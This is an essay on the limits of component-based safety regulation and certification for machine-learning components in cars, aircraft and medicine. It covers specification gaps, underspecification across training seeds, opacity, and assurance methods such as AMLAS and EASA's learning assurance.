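# Opacity, emergent behaviour and the limits of component-based safety regulation for machine-learning systems

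## How safety regulation approves a product through its parts

Safety regulation of products such as cars, aircraft, medical devices and industrial machines applies mostly before sale. The maker shows that a design meets a set of requirements, and an authority accepts the evidence, though in some countries the maker's own declaration is enough. Much of the evidence concerns parts, because a car or an aircraft contains thousands of them from many suppliers. A component is a part that engineers can specify, build, test and replace on its own. Component-based regulation approves a product by checking its components against specifications and inferring from the results whether the whole product is safe. Design-time compliance means that the maker shows once, before anyone buys or uses the product, that a fixed design meets the requirements.

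Manufacturers now also use learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Examples include programs that detect pedestrians in a car's camera images and programs that mark suspicious shadows on X-rays. Several lawyers and safety engineers have argued that component-based regulation fits such parts poorly. Whether they are right depends a good deal on how this kind of regulation works and on its assumptions.

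### From hazard to certificate

Engineers call the discipline behind this method functional safety. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a standards body for electrical equipment, defines it as the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs (IEC, 2004). A sensor that cuts power to a motor before the windings overheat is an example. Heat-resistant insulation on the windings protects against the same hazard but falls outside the definition because it has no inputs to respond to. The commission's general standard for functional safety is IEC 61508, which committees in particular industries have adapted to their own products.

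The guide uses the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which an operator lifts to clean the blade. A hazard analysis comes first. It might show that lifting the cover more than 5 millimetres must trigger the brake, and that the blade must stop within one second. The risk assessment that follows is based on how bad the injury could be (an amputated hand or a bruise) and how often the operator lifts the cover (many times a day or less than once a month). These two steps produce two kinds of requirement: what the safety function must do, and how likely it must be to work when needed. Both must be complete before anyone designs the interlock switch, the circuit or the brake.

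The second requirement is a safety integrity level, or SIL, from 1 (lowest) to 4 (highest). A later overview (IEC, 2022) ties each level to a band of risk reduction, the factor by which the safety function makes an accident rarer. If a machine without protection would kill someone about once in 10 years, a safety function with a risk reduction of 80, which is in the SIL 1 band, would reduce that to about once in 800 years.

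| Level | Risk reduction factor | An accident expected once in 10 years becomes one in |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | over 10, up to 100 | 100 to 1,000 years |
| SIL 2 | over 100, up to 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 years |
| SIL 3 | over 1,000, up to 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 years |
| SIL 4 | over 10,000, up to 100,000 | 100,000 to 1,000,000 years |

The level applies to the whole function, from sensor through control logic to brake, though suppliers also sell parts built to the standard for use in many different machines.

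For road vehicles the adapted standard is ISO 26262, which the International Organization for Standardization first published in 2011 for passenger cars. ISO (2018) replaced that edition with one that also covers trucks and buses. Its levels run from A to D, and an analyst finds the level by rating how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in the situation where the harm could happen, and how easily the driver or others could still avoid it. Van Eikema Hommes (2016) works through an example in *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems*, a review for the US road safety agency. A driver leaves a highway on a tightly curved ramp with adaptive cruise control switched on. The radar may not follow the curve, and the car may run into the one ahead. Severity gets the top rating, but the situation is fairly rare and the standard's tables class the loss of a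 driver aid as easy to control. The combined result is "QM", the label for hazards that ordinary quality management can handle. Van Eikema Hommes doubted that anyone had shown drivers to be so capable, given pilots' trouble with cockpit automation. The final rating has to follow the worst driving situation, so it may still be higher for this hazard. Even so, the example shows that the rating, which governs the rest of the design, depends heavily on judgement.

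The work then follows a sequence that engineers draw as a letter V. They work down the left side by turning the requirements for the whole product into requirements for its systems and then for single parts. They build the parts at the bottom, then work up the right side by testing each part, joining the parts, testing the assembly and finally testing the finished product against the hazards they started from. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a committee of US scientists and engineers, describes allocation, a step on the left side in which designers divide the tolerable risk among subsystems and components and set a target for each. They may have to add a second kind of sensor to meet a target.

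The way up includes both verification and validation, which are easy to confuse. Verification means checking that a part or a system meets its specification, while validation means checking that the specification was the right one for its safety purpose. A brake that stops a blade in one second, as its specification requires, passes verification but fails validation if an operator's hand can reach the blade in half a second.

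The last step is certification, which for cars in the European Union takes the form of type approval. The consolidated vehicle regulation on EUR-Lex (2024) defines this as an authority certifying that a type of vehicle, system, component or separate technical unit meets the legal and technical requirements. A headlamp can therefore have its own approval. *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) also provides for approval of the whole vehicle, and for a certificate of conformity in which the manufacturer states that a particular car matches the approved type. Each car that leaves the factory relies on the authority's examination of the type. ISO 26262 is voluntary, but IEC notes that safety regulators use international standards as their measure of accepted good practice.

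Software was already hard to fit into this scheme before machine learning arrived. Engineers can estimate how often relays of a given make will fail, because relays wear out. Programs fail because they contain mistakes, which cause harm whenever certain inputs trigger them. The aviation standard for software, DO-178C, therefore rejects failure-rate calculations for programs, as Van Eikema Hommes reports, and grades software only by how serious the consequences of an error would be. The more serious the consequences, the more rigorously developers must write, review and test the software. The evidence that software is safe has thus always been partly evidence about how people developed it. This evidence is weaker than a measured failure rate, and it presupposes requirements against which someone can review the code.

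### Two detectors and one pedestrian

The reasoning from parts to the whole is often a matter of multiplying probabilities. Take a car with two pedestrian detectors, one using a camera and one using radar. Each misses a pedestrian once in 1,000 cases, a case being one person in the car's path. The car brakes if either detector reports someone, so it fails to brake only when both miss. The chance of that is

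P(both miss) = P(camera misses) × P(radar misses, given that the camera has missed).

If the misses are independent, the second factor is the radar's ordinary miss rate, and the result is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. Designers like redundancy largely because it can combine two mediocre parts into a very good system.

Multiplying the two miss rates is valid only if the radar still misses one in 1,000 of the pedestrians whom the camera misses. If the radar instead misses exactly the same people as the camera, both fail together once in 1,000 cases and the second detector adds nothing. Each detector's own miss rate is one in 1,000 in both situations, so testing the detectors separately cannot show which situation applies. Someone has to test the pair on the same cases, or give a convincing reason why the causes of their misses are unrelated. The rates must also come from the conditions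 in which the car will drive, and the logic that combines the two detectors' reports must work.

Safety engineers know this condition well. One of their standard tools, the fault tree, is a diagram that traces an accident back to the part failures that could produce it and combines their probabilities. Fault trees assume independent failures, "which is not always true", as Van Eikema Hommes pointed out in *Assessment of the ISO 26262 Standard* (2012). ISO 26262, the car standard, lets designers split a strict requirement into easier ones for two redundant elements only if the elements are sufficiently independent; otherwise each must meet the original level. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) applies this rule to the chain from camera, radar and lidar (a laser rangefinder) to the software that decides what the car does. The part of the standard that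 contains the rule, ISO (2018), also sets requirements for analysing dependent failures, which tend to occur together.

That part has another limit, which matters more for learned components. It does not address nominal performance, its term for how well a system does its job when nothing in it is broken. A camera detector that misses a person in a dark coat has usually not malfunctioned. A separate standard, ISO 21448, now covers the risks that arise when a system operates as intended but meets a situation it cannot handle.

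### What a trained model is

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. A vision model can have millions or billions. To make a pedestrian detector, developers collect images and have people mark every pedestrian in them. A training program then runs the images through the model, compares the model's output with the marks and computes a single number, the loss, which measures how wrong the output was. It adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this many times. Developers don't write rules for identifying pedestrians by their legs or upright shape. Given a new image, the trained model might return the outline of a box and a score of 0.93 for "pedestrian", and the car's designers choose the score above which the car brakes. The National Academies note that training rarely brings the loss to zero, and even a loss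 of zero on the training images would not guarantee a correct output on the next image.

Developers normally freeze the weights once training ends, so each car applies the same weights to every image, however much it drives. Most deployed models are fixed in this way between updates and do not learn from use. To update a model, the maker gathers cases that it handled badly, trains a new version and sends it out. The National Academies consider this "outer loop" necessary for systems that work in open surroundings such as public roads, because such systems will always meet things that were absent from the training data.

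### Four assumptions

The road from hazard analysis to certificate makes sense only if certain things hold of the parts. There are four of them:

1. Someone can specify each part, that is, write down what it must do in enough detail to check the part against the text.
2. A competent person can inspect the part and learn from the inspection why it behaves as it does and what it will do next.
3. Parts combine predictably, so that evidence about each one supports a conclusion about the whole.
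4. The product in use stays as the authority approved it.

The case against component-based regulation of machine learning is that learned components violate all four of the assumptions it relies on. A set of training examples replaces the written specification. The weights can be inspected, but reading them explains almost nothing. This is called opacity, which means that inspection does not tell a competent person why a system acts as it does or what it will do next. Two learned detectors may fail on the same unusual pedestrian, so one may not catch what the other misses. And a maker who retrains the model every few months soon has a product on the road that the authority never examined.

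*Inside the Pyramid* (Smith, 2022), by a software architect who worked with a University of York research programme on autonomous systems, compares an older case, aircraft propellers, with a newer one, automated lane keeping in cars. Propellers have a fixed list of hazardous effects, and the maker shows that no failure of a single component can lead to any of them. Lane keeping has no such list, and engineers have to model how the components interact with one another and with the surrounding traffic before they can say which states are dangerous.

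Still, the four assumptions were idealisations long before cars used neural networks. IEC 61508 defines a class of low-complexity systems, in which every component has well-defined ways of failing and engineers can work out completely what the system will do when a fault occurs. The example in IEC's guide is a few limit switches that cut the power to a motor. The guide accepts that for most programmable equipment nobody can in practice determine every way of failing or test all possible behaviour. IEC also cites a study by Britain's Health and Safety Executive of 34 incidents involving control systems in chemical plants and machinery. The primary cause lay in the specification in 44 per cent of them, and in changes made after the equipment had gone into service in 20 per cent. The sample is small and includes only cases where something had gone wrong, so it can't be used to estimate how often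 specifications fail in general. But it does show that faulty specifications and later changes caused incidents in ordinary control systems, without machine learning. It seems fairer, then, to ask how much further learned components depart from assumptions that never held perfectly, and whether the usual remedies still work for them.

### Scherer's early statement

The American lawyer Matthew Scherer made an early legal version of the argument in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), where he wrote that the traditional methods of regulation seem "particularly unsuited" to intelligent and autonomous machines. By traditional methods he meant product licensing, oversight of research and development, and liability for damages, so his criticism covers more than component-based approval.

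Scherer's argument about control before sale rests mostly on how people make AI. Developers need little visible infrastructure, may work far apart, and assemble systems from pieces that others wrote without a common plan. Scherer's example is scikit-learn, a free library of machine-learning code. Its contributors had made more than 18,000 changes by April 2015, including nineteen that nine people in at least four countries made on a single day. Scherer also thought AI systems were unlikely to be as transparent as cars. A car has about 30,000 physical parts, but its designers, parts makers and mechanics all understand how those parts interact.

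Scherer, however, used "opacity" mainly to mean secrecy, since companies keep their code to themselves and outsiders cannot easily reconstruct it. The article notes that the law can address this by requiring companies to publish their code and specifications, or by rewarding those that do. Publication helps much less with a trained model, because a reader can have all its weights and still not know why it mistook a cyclist for a signpost. Scherer comes closer to this difficulty when discussing foreseeability. In results from C-Path, a program trained to study breast cancer tissue, the tissue around a tumour predicted the course of a patient's disease better than the cancer cells themselves, contrary to prevailing medical opinion. Scherer argued that developers want surprises of this sort, so the law will have to deal with behaviour that developers hoped for in general terms, even though nobody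 foresaw it in detail.

Parts of Scherer's article are dated. Much of its concern about foreseeability is with systems that keep learning after they leave the maker. For a model with frozen weights, that concern arises with each new version rather than during daily use. Scherer still saw a role for regulation and proposed an agency that would certify AI systems before sale. Certification would be voluntary, but makers and operators of certified systems would have limited liability, while those of uncertified systems would be liable for any harm regardless of fault.

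### Approval without taking the product apart

Safety law was never wholly component-based. US motor vehicle standards are mostly performance standards. The road safety agency sets the required result and the test conditions, and manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles pass. A crash test measures what happens to the dummy, so nobody has to work out how the car's body will behave from the properties of its welds. Drug regulators go further, approving a drug largely on the results of trials in patients, sometimes when no one can fully explain how it works.

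Oversight also continues after approval. IEC 61508 covers operation, maintenance and modification until the equipment is scrapped, and airlines inspect and replace parts on a fixed schedule for as long as an aircraft flies. According to Smith, monitoring and recalls have long accompanied the pass-or-fail test. VDA, the German car industry's association, says that Europe's earlier approval procedure for vehicles consisted mainly of testing prototypes, and that the 2018 regulation also requires member states to make regular spot checks on vehicles already approved for the market.

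Opacity alone therefore does not rule out approval, since regulators approve some medicines that nobody can fully explain. However, drug trials and crash tests rely heavily on the last of the four assumptions. The tablet in the pharmacy has the same composition as the tablet in the trial, and the car in the showroom has the same frame as the car that was crash-tested.

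## Learned components have no written specification

The brake on the rotating blade must stop the blade within one second, and anyone with a timer can check whether it does. A requirement for a pedestrian detector can look just as definite. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example that when a car is 50 metres from a crossing, its object detector must identify the pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct position. However, the detector's input is a grid of numbers for the colour of each pixel, and the car needs machine learning for this task because nobody can write a rule that separates the grids with a pedestrian in them from those without.

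Engineers can write a partial specification. Hawkins and colleagues divide the requirement into several narrower ones. The box that the detector draws must be at most 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that holds the whole person. The position must be within 5 pixels of the true one, and the detector must report whether anyone is present with an accuracy of at least 0.93, whatever the person's pose. These requirements can be checked only on images in which someone has already marked the people, and they still do not define a person. They also allow seven errors in every hundred without limiting which seven, although some errors are much more dangerous than others (reading a 40 mph sign as 70, for example, is much more dangerous than reading it as 30). Hawkins and colleagues call the difference between what people intend and what the explicit requirements contain the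 "semantic gap". They think it is very hard to write a complete set of concrete requirements for a system that works in open surroundings.

The labels are themselves human judgements. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of a program that reads retinal scans, in which three specialists supplied the diagnoses. The same model had 30 per cent fewer errors when the specialists settled their disagreements by discussion than when their majority vote counted as the right answer.

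### A specification made of examples

The National Academies describe the specification of a learned component as a set of training examples. Finding 3-4 of their report is that designers need to specify how much training data a component requires and how the data must vary, for example in weather, lighting or the height of other vehicles. Designers can train the component on increasing amounts of data, plot its accuracy, and estimate from the curve how much more data it needs to reach a target accuracy.

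A specification made of examples is always incomplete, because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. For a program that recognises road signs, Hawkins and colleagues count 16,856 combinations of 43 kinds of sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of concealment. Adding five levels of dirt on the lens would raise the number to 84,280. Listing the combinations can help the team find gaps in its data, such as having no picture of a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. But one picture per combination would still cover little of the variation among pictures that fit the same description.

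Safety depends on assuming that the component behaves smoothly between the examples. If the detector finds a person at 20 metres and at 30 metres, it should also find that person at 25. The National Academies note that some learning algorithms have difficulty with this.

The British study of control-system incidents showed that written specifications also have gaps, but a reviewer can find them by reading the specification and asking, for example, what happens when the cover is half open. A reviewer of a million training images has to think of the missing case unprompted, and what the network will do in that case depends on how training happened to fill the gap.

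### Fifty networks with the same score

Sometimes a component learns the wrong rule in training. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as critical evidence of a bear. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a program for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink with which doctors had marked suspicious ones. Both systems relied on spurious correlations, in which a feature accompanies the right answer in the training data but not always in use. Testing on more images from the same source will not reveal the problem, because those images contain the same snow and ink. Finding 3-6 therefore calls for tests aimed at such correlations. Engineers can replace the background of an image and see whether the answer changes, or examine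 which parts of the image produced the answer.

D'Amour and colleagues were more interested in data that leave the choice of model open than in misleading data like those in the ink example. They call a training process underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. One of their illustrations is a standard model of an epidemic, with a transmission rate β and an average infectious period D. Early case counts determine only the growth rate, β − 1/D. A rate of 0.3 a day with a period of 10 days gives 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, and a rate of 0.7 with a period of 2 days gives 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, so both fit the first weeks equally well. At the peak, however, about 30 per cent of the population is infectious in the first epidemic and less than 5 per cent in the second.

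To see whether this happens in practice, the researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image-recognition network, on the same images with the same code. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that fixes the arbitrary choices in training, such as the starting weights. The researchers also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that had already been trained on a much bigger collection of images. They tested all the copies on ordinary images and on altered or unusual ones.

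| Test images | ResNet-50: mean accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT: mean accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Everyday objects in unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Reduced contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |

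The 50 copies of ResNet-50 scored almost the same on ordinary images. On pixelated images the spread in scores was more than twenty times as large, with a fairly good copy recognising about 22 images in 100 and a fairly poor one about 17. A copy's score on ordinary images did not reliably predict its score on the altered ones.

The alterations were the strongest in the benchmark, and the spread was much smaller for brightness and unusual settings. The medical results are closer to real use. Ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease, again differing only in their random start, varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test. There were only 287 test cases from the new camera, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, but the researchers calculated that sample size was unlikely to explain the difference.

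Later work has found the same pattern elsewhere. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), six speech-recognition models that differed only in their seed had word error rates within 0.04 percentage points of one another on recordings like those in training, but up to 8.57 points apart on another collection of recordings. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) applies the idea to medical imaging and uses simulations to show that, because of differences between seeds, developers need more evidence to claim that one model outperforms another.

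A certificate can therefore cover one particular set of weights but not the training procedure that produced them. A factory that follows the approved drawings makes nearly the same headlamp every time, but a developer who repeats the approved training with a new seed may get a detector that passes the same test and behaves differently in rain. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing explicitly for every required behaviour that the standard test does not guarantee. That seems right, but someone then has to list those behaviours, which means writing a specification.

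### Telling whether the car is where it should be

If nobody can specify the detector for all conditions, the maker can try to limit the conditions in which it is used. The operational domain is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work, for instance motorways, by day, in good weather. The car must be able to detect whether it is inside that domain. A satellite receiver and a clock can identify the road and the time without machine learning. Fog and rain are harder to detect, and may require another learned component that uses camera images.

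That component is also specified by a set of examples, and it makes the same kinds of mistake. The National Academies conclude that such errors could threaten the safety of the system. Suppose the car recognises fog 95 times in 100, and its pedestrian detector is reliable only in clear air. In the other five cases, the car drives on with a detector that nobody has shown to work in fog. The maker can set the fog alarm to react sooner, but false alarms will then keep the car from driving on more clear days. Both programs may also depend on the same camera, so a dirty lens could affect both.

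New things also appear inside the domain. The retraining loop that the National Academies consider necessary on public roads (Finding 3-3) can start only once the system detects something new. Networks are poor at this because they learn to represent only the aspects of an image that helped with the training task. If a new kind of vehicle differs from familiar ones in a respect that never varied in training, the network may represent it as a familiar one. Collecting examples of novelty is also somewhat paradoxical, because a team that finds a new kind of object will usually want to train on it, after which it is no longer new. Teams can hold back some known unusual objects for testing, but this works only if future new objects resemble the ones they held back.

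The two most important findings follow from this. Finding 3-7 is that the validity of learned components depends on assumptions that nobody can check before deployment, especially that the training data vary in every important way that new or out-of-domain inputs will. Finding 3-8 is that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because their statistical methods discount rare events and cannot guarantee consistent performance under all operating conditions.

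Finding 3-7 is hard to dispute, though it is not entirely specific to machine learning. The designers of the blade guard could not prove that they had thought of every hazard either, but they had only a short list of parts and movements to consider. Finding 3-8 is a judgement about components as they were in 2025, and the committee expected that redesign could change it. It proposed dividing the operational domain into scenarios and engineering the data so that the component reaches a verified accuracy in each scenario, including rare ones. Ordinary training instead achieves a better average result by allowing poor results in rare cases.

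The committee also wants the rest of the car to allow for mistakes. Learned components have significant error rates, partly because sensors miss things (Finding 3-1), so the system should act to reduce or hedge against uncertainty (Finding 3-2). For example, a car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead can slow down and look again. The detector must therefore give a confidence level with each answer, and these levels must be calibrated (Finding 3-5), which means that answers given with 99 per cent confidence are right 99 per cent of the time. In the eye-disease experiment, D'Amour and colleagues compared two of their networks and found that their calibration was nearly identical for the four familiar types of camera but markedly different for the fifth. Calibration may therefore fail in unfamiliar conditions, where the car most needs it.

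### The York method

Engineers have not accepted that the missing specification ends the matter. The AMLAS method of Hawkins and colleagues, who worked at the University of York, treats the gap as something to document and argue about. It has six stages:

1. The team takes the safety requirements for the whole system and decides which of them the learned component must meet. A second sensor of another kind, or a human who checks the output, can make the component's share lighter.
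2. The team translates that share into measurable requirements for performance and robustness, like those for boxes and pixels above. Domain experts review them, or the team simulates a system that obeys them and observes whether it is safe.
3. The team writes requirements for the data and collects three separate sets, one for development, one for the developers' own tests and one for verification.
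4. The developers train candidate models, compare them on the internal test set and log their main decisions.
5. The team verifies the chosen model against the requirements, using data that the developers have never seen.
6. The team builds the model into the system and tests the two together.

Each stage also produces a written argument. Together these arguments form a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the component is acceptably safe for a stated use.

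The third stage does most to replace the missing specification. The data must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and the team must define each term for its product. For a car, relevance may mean that every image comes from a camera mounted where the car's camera will be. As an example of poor balance, Hawkins and colleagues cite a model for predicting acute kidney failure. Men made up 93.6 per cent of its training data, although hospitals would use it for women too. The people who collect the verification data try to break the model, so they look for difficult combinations of conditions that are rare in normal driving. They keep these from the developers, who could otherwise train the model to pass those cases without fixing the underlying weakness.

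AMLAS exposes gaps in the specification so that an assessor can ask about each one, but it does not fill them. Where data are missing, the team has to write a justification. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a young child running in front of a fast car, which is a clear safety concern but cannot be staged for filming. Simulated images can help, but the team then has to argue that the simulation is close enough to reality. AMLAS also takes the acceptable level of risk from the safety analysis of the whole system. It was written mainly for models that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed afterwards.

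The car industry has had a related document, ISO/PAS 8800 on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles, since December 2024. It extends the approach of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to learned components. (A PAS, or publicly available specification, is guidance that ISO publishes before a full standard is ready.) ISO/PAS 8800 calls for much the same chain of evidence, from safety requirements through data sets and testing to an assurance argument, followed by monitoring on the road. It provides a framework for the argument, but the maker sets the acceptable error rate for a given detector.

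### Learning assurance in aviation

Under the aviation software standard DO-178C, developers trace code back to requirements and check that their tests have exercised its whole structure, which helps to expose code that no requirement calls for. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain why neither check works for a neural network. No requirement corresponds to an individual weight, and a single test case can achieve 100 per cent coverage because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree.

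The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes "learning assurance" in place of these checks. The applicant must show, through planned and systematic work, that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model performs well enough on new and disturbed inputs. Engineers draw the process as a W because it adds a second V, for data, training and model verification, to the usual V-shaped development process.

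EUROCAE, a European body for aviation equipment standards, and the engineering society SAE International are jointly writing a similar standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), their slides for a meeting with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes safety in machine learning in terms of performance at thresholds and accepted error. This is a change from DO-178C, which rejects failure rates for software.

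The first issue of the standard will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and do not adapt in service, and only at software level C or below. Aviation software levels run from A, where an error could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. EASA will also initially refuse learned components at levels A and B.

Neither scheme is final. EASA proposed its first rules on trustworthy AI on 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). The comment period closed in March 2026, and in September the agency had yet to publish its responses (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June EASA also released a draft of wider technical guidance, extended to cover reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) and advanced automation. The joint standard, ED-324, is late. After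 a first ballot brought in about 1,800 comments, the committee aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

The regulators also disagree about what counts as evidence. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that the draft standard concentrates on how developers work and gives too little attention to the network installed in the aircraft. The agency wants applicants to set requirements for measurable properties of that network, such as its expected error, its sensitivity to small input changes, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs.

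The FAA has already agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to show compliance for one neural network, which recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The pilot can ignore the advice, and the network falls in level D. This shows that a learned component can fit into existing certification, though the regulator and the company deliberately chose an easy case.

### Networks small enough to verify

Some networks can be formally verified, which provides stronger evidence than any test. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property for every input in a given range. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. An early version looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, and developers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in less than three megabytes. Guy Katz and colleagues then verified properties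 of these networks in *Reluplex* (2017).

Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the speeds of the two aircraft. One property concerns situations where the other aircraft is straight ahead and coming closer. The researchers expressed this situation as inequalities, including a distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet and a direction within 0.06 radians of dead ahead. For all inputs that satisfy the inequalities, the network must not advise that the drone is clear of conflict.

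The proof relies on the fact that each of the network's 300 internal units either passes on its input, if that is positive, or outputs zero. If we fix which units are on (passing on their input) and which are off, the whole network is a linear function, and a solver can check the property with ordinary algebra. There are 2^300 possible on-off patterns, but the solver can rule out most of them without examining each one. It proved several properties and, for some others, found inputs that violated them.

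This does not carry over to a camera, partly because image networks are much larger. A standard ResNet-50 takes in 150,528 numbers (224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each) instead of five, and has about 25 million weights. The National Academies found that formal methods do not scale to large, deep networks. Better solvers may change that, but someone would still have to specify the property to prove. A few inequalities can describe "straight ahead and coming closer" but not "contains a pedestrian". Language models have the same problem, since no formula identifies the questions to which a given answer would be dangerous.

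Researchers can specify local robustness for images, which means that the network's answer stays the same if no pixel of a given photograph changes by more than a small amount. A proof of this property covers only that photograph and doesn't extend to a different pedestrian. It may also no longer hold after the network is retrained. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports a gap of 83 per cent in provable robustness between the best and worst of ten networks that differed only in their seed.

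ACAS Xu and the cruise-altitude adviser are both small networks that replaced existing calculations, a large table in one case and a slow algorithm in the other, so engineers can compare each network's output with what the calculation would have given. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) tests its version of the W-shaped process on a similar collision-avoidance system, in which the network again serves as compression. These learned components still have something close to a written specification. No such calculation exists for detecting pedestrians, so engineers have to compare the detector's output with the marks people made on the images.

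## Opacity and what inspection can show

An authority might approve a pedestrian detector that has no complete specification if an inspector could see how it recognises people, but even a competent inspector cannot see this in an opaque detector. Opacity depends partly on who is inspecting and how long they have. Reading out the 25 million weights of a ResNet-50 at one a second would take more than nine months, and the reader would still not know how the network recognises anything.

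### Secrecy, expertise and scale

The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three kinds of opacity in *How the machine thinks* (2016), an article about systems such as spam filters and credit scoring. A company or government may keep a system secret. The people who want to understand it may lack technical training. Or the mathematics a large model has learned may not match the way people reason, so that even an expert with full access cannot follow it.

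Disclosure rules deal fairly well with secrecy, the kind of opacity Scherer mainly had in mind, because a company can protect its trade secrets by showing its code to the regulator in confidence. Lack of expertise is more a matter of money, because the regulator has to employ people who can read the code. Neither remedy removes the mismatch between machine-learning systems and human reasoning. Almada (2023), in *Regulating Machine Learning by Design*, accordingly describes these systems as opaque to technical experts as well as to untrained observers.

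The law can still reduce the mismatch by restricting what companies build. Almada suggests requiring interpretable techniques for tasks where a simpler model does well enough. One such task is predicting which stroke patients will die within six months. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, used the records of a large stroke trial to train models that predict this from 25 facts about a patient, such as age and blood pressure. One was a logistic regression, which adds up a score whose terms a doctor can read one by one. Given a patient who died and a patient who survived, it assigned the higher risk to the patient who died 79.4 per cent of the time, compared with 78.9 per cent for a neural network. Requiring readable models would not make these predictions less accurate, but it would end pedestrian detection by camera, which requires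 machine learning.

### The last output and the next one

Explaining an output after it occurs is a different problem from predicting the next one. Doctors knew for decades that aspirin would relieve pain before anyone could explain why. Investigators can often explain a plane crash that nobody could have predicted.

When a model's weights are frozen, anyone who has the model and the exact image can run it and see the output. But an approval also has to cover images that no camera has taken yet, so the inspector needs a general statement, such as that the detector finds everyone within 50 metres in daylight. Testing particular images supports that statement only to the extent that they represent the other images it covers.

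Explaining a past output is often easier, if the car has stored its input. After an accident, engineers can rerun the stored images, changing one thing at a time, such as the colour of the pedestrian's coat, to find out what would have altered the output. Record-keeping rules help make the necessary data available. Almada mentions the European Union's draft AI Act, which required high-risk systems to log events automatically but let designers choose the technical method. Such logs are most useful to courts and accident investigators, since an authority deciding on an approval has no accident to replay.

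### An argument with a gap in it

The argument from opacity against approval goes roughly as follows:

1. An authority approves a product by inspecting its design.
2. The weights of a learned component do not reveal its behaviour to an inspector.
3. So inspection cannot support the approval of a product that depends on a learned component.

Premise 1 describes functional safety better than crash tests or drug trials, which measure results. Premise 2 depends on the inspector's tools, which have improved. Even if both premises hold, the conclusion concerns only inspection. An authority might still approve the product on other evidence, as people already do with several things they cannot see into.

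Medicines are the best-known case. The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that medicine routinely accepts opaque treatments, and is right to. Doctors have used lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century without knowing why it works. They have also made mistakes by trusting plausible explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that it didn't. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to try to prevent it. They developed more cancer than the control group, and the researchers stopped the trial early.

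London concluded that where people understand causes poorly, they should trust careful measurement over explanation, and that a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models would lead to deaths. London's conditions are that regulators limit each system to the tasks for which its accuracy has been measured, that developers test it on several data sets and then in trials against standard care, and that audits continue after that. Hatherley, of Monash University, has since defended the value of interpretability in medicine against this line of argument.

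London's case seems strong enough to refute premise 1 as a universal rule. It gives much less support to component-based regulation, because a drug trial tests the finished tablet in patients, and the equivalent for a car would test the whole car in traffic. Doctors can also monitor a patient and stop the treatment, whereas a car brakes or fails to brake before anyone can review the detector's output. In a 2025 review of the arguments on both sides, Blackman found a compelling case against black-box algorithms that act autonomously in medicine, but not against unexplained medical AI in general.

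Human drivers are opaque too. Examiners license them after a few checks and a short drive, without inspecting their brains. United Nations University's *Rational Opacity* argues more generally that AI replaces one form of opacity with another, although people can question a flawed human judgement and appeal against it. The short drive is enough largely because examiners already know a great deal about people. Someone who parks neatly and gives way at junctions will almost certainly not mistake the moon for a yellow traffic light, as Teslas have. Nobody has comparable background knowledge about networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained copies of ResNet-50 in the same way, and the copies still performed differently on altered images. A fault in a detector's weights is also present in every car that uses them, whereas a bad driver endangers people around one car.

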